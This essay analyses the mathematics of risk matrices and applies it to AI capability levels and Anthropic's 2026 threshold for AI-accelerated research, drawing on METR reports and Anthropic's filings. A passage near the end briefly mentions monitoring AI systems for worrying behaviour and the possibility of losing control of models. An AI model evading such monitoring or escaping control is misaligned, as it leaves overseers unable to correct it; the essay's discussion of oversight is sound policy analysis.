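In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of risk matrices, which are grids with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a color in each cell. Companies and governments use these grids to assess risks in areas ranging from terrorism to construction projects.

The simplest matrix has four cells. Suppose a hazard counts as likely if its probability is above 50 percent, and as severe if its harm is above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Hazards that are both likely and severe are red, those that are neither are green, and the rest are yellow. A hazard's expected harm is its probability multiplied by its harm.

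| Hazard | Probability | Harm | Expected harm | Color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 35 | 14 | Green |
| B | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Yellow |
| C | 45% | 90 | 40.5 | Yellow |

Hazard B has a quarter of A's expected harm but gets the worse color. B and C share a color, although C's expected harm is almost 12 times B's.

Cox showed that such reversals can be systematic. For both A and B, the probability in percent and the harm add up to 75. If that were true of all the hazards a company faced, every green hazard would have an expected harm of at least 12.5 and every yellow one would have less. A manager who dealt with the yellow hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random. Real hazards often follow a similar pattern, because the most severe ones tend to be rare.

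A finer grid reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With five columns, the lowest-probability column runs from 0 to 20 percent, so its cell for the worst harm covers everything from almost no risk to an expected harm of nearly 20. If the designer colors that cell red, some red risks will be smaller than some green ones. If the designer colors it green, a 19 percent chance of the worst possible outcome will look safe. Cox proved that no cell in the lowest-probability column, where catastrophic risks usually belong, can be red if every red risk has to be larger than every green one.

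A cautious person might reasonably fear B more than A, whatever the expected harm, because a harm of 70 could be irreversible. A designer who takes this view should state how much extra weight severe harms get, since nobody can work that out from the colors.

### What applies to capability levels

A capability threshold uses a single scale of what a model can do, so it avoids the reversals that come from combining likelihood with severity. If the tests are accurate, a more capable model never gets a lower level in the same category. Very different models can still share a level, because "High" covers everything from just above its own threshold to just below the one for "Critical".

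Cox also warned that two people can rate the same risk differently when the categories are vague, and this applies to words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". METR says that xAI and Magic, unlike most other companies, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. These leave less room for interpretation, but they don't measure the probability of a catastrophe.

Readers who treat a capability level as a level of risk can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a thousand people try to misuse each of two models. The first is rated High, but its safeguards block 99 percent of attempts. Of the ten attempts that remain, 2 percent succeed, for an average of 0.2 successes. The second is rated below High and has no safeguards, and 0.5 percent of attempts succeed, for an average of 5. The model with the lower level causes 25 times as much harm.

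Cox's whole critique applies to ratings of overall risk, which combine likelihood and severity in one word. Anthropic publishes such ratings in its risk reports. In February 2026 it rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research "very low". METR agreed with the rating, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before AI could fully automate it.

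In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, says the company was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because its best task-based tests had become saturated. Readers who saw only the rating would not have known this.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Besides rating risk, Anthropic has a threshold for how far AI is automating the company's own research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI-assisted progress at twice the normal pace, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. This doubling counts only if automation plausibly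 accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend, if continued, seems likely to speed up progress even more.

This differs from making researchers twice as productive, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait weeks for a training run. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

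Between August and November 2026, the public account of whether Anthropic had met the threshold changed several times.

| Date | Source | What it stated |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report | AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of 2 |
| October 26 | Anthropic's stock-market filing | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment to the filing | This had already happened in the past, and the company might "imminently meet" the threshold |
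| November 5 | METR's two reports | Progress had roughly doubled by October, and Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15 |
| November 9 | Document accompanying the model Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic did not consider that this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the filing | Anthropic had met the threshold |

METR had calculated 1.97 for one indicator and thought the August report understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the private version that its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15, so the company's conclusion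 was defensible.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report, so anyone comparing the two reports has to check which version of the threshold applies to each.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic made the November 10 announcement in a passage of its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for people considering buying its shares. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote that it had relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is consistent with its statement the day before, which concerned only Mythos 5.2.

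"Threshold met" means that Anthropic believes AI is about to double the pace of AI progress, or may already have done so. Readers can't tell from the label which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The label also doesn't mean that catastrophe has become likely, since a company can develop models twice as fast and still control them, or lose control of models it develops more slowly.

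METR's estimates show how much uncertainty a yes-or-no threshold can hide. Most of its team thought that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. On Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges run from well below a doubling to well above it.

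The answer also depends on the baseline. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If the earlier pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, then AI added 0.8, and the pace without it would have been 1.2. Progress is then twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic's policy uses both kinds of comparison. The calculation is rough, because the 80 percent is a subjective estimate and AI had already helped somewhat earlier, but it shows how careful people could disagree about whether the doubling has happened. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the view of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

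### The evidence behind the announcement

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. However, METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models itself. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so it avoids the conflict of interest that rating agencies had, although AI companies do give it free access to their models.

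The public can check much less. The evidence Anthropic redacted included forecasts of how future models would perform, which matter especially here because Anthropic based its decision on expectations. METR had seen some of the forecasts, but it published its reports five days before the announcement, so it did not assess the decision.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. This is a serious reason, since a disclosure that sped up every developer would increase the risk the threshold is meant to control. But METR published its central estimate and a range without revealing the methods behind them. Anthropic could probably do the same for the acceleration it expects, and add a rough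 date.

Meeting a threshold should also lead to specific action. Zinner writes that at this one, Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by employees or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models pursue the goals it intends, and risk reports with outside review. In its policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but warns that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

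### Why developers use levels

Developers' best argument for levels is that they commit a company to act before it can be certain of the danger. A company can test whether a model has an ability that would make a catastrophe possible, even though nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the company decides in advance what it will do when it finds that ability, it has less opportunity to argue itself out of acting when a release is near and the safeguards are expensive.

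The argument is strongest when waiting costs much more than a false alarm. Suppose extra safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth buying once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 percent, so a company that waited until danger was more likely than not would wait far too long.

Two decisions from 2025 fit this reasoning. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections to keep it from helping with weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out, as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. In both cases "High", or its equivalent, meant that the company could not show the model was safe enough for weaker protections. The companies were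 right to act, though the label did not prove that either model was dangerous.

Waiting for proof of AI-accelerated research has another drawback. By the time a faster trend shows up in benchmarks, researchers have already built the models behind it, and those models may be helping to build the next ones. Anthropic admitted that it had recognized an acceleration only afterwards, so it was sensible to let expectations count. An announcement based only on observed results would have had firmer evidence but come later.

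However, the commitment is weak because the company that makes it also interprets the evidence and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before Anthropic met its research threshold, it had already dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. By contrast, a nuclear plant operator can't change the NRC's threshold between white and yellow after a bad inspection, or choose what happens when the plant crosses it.
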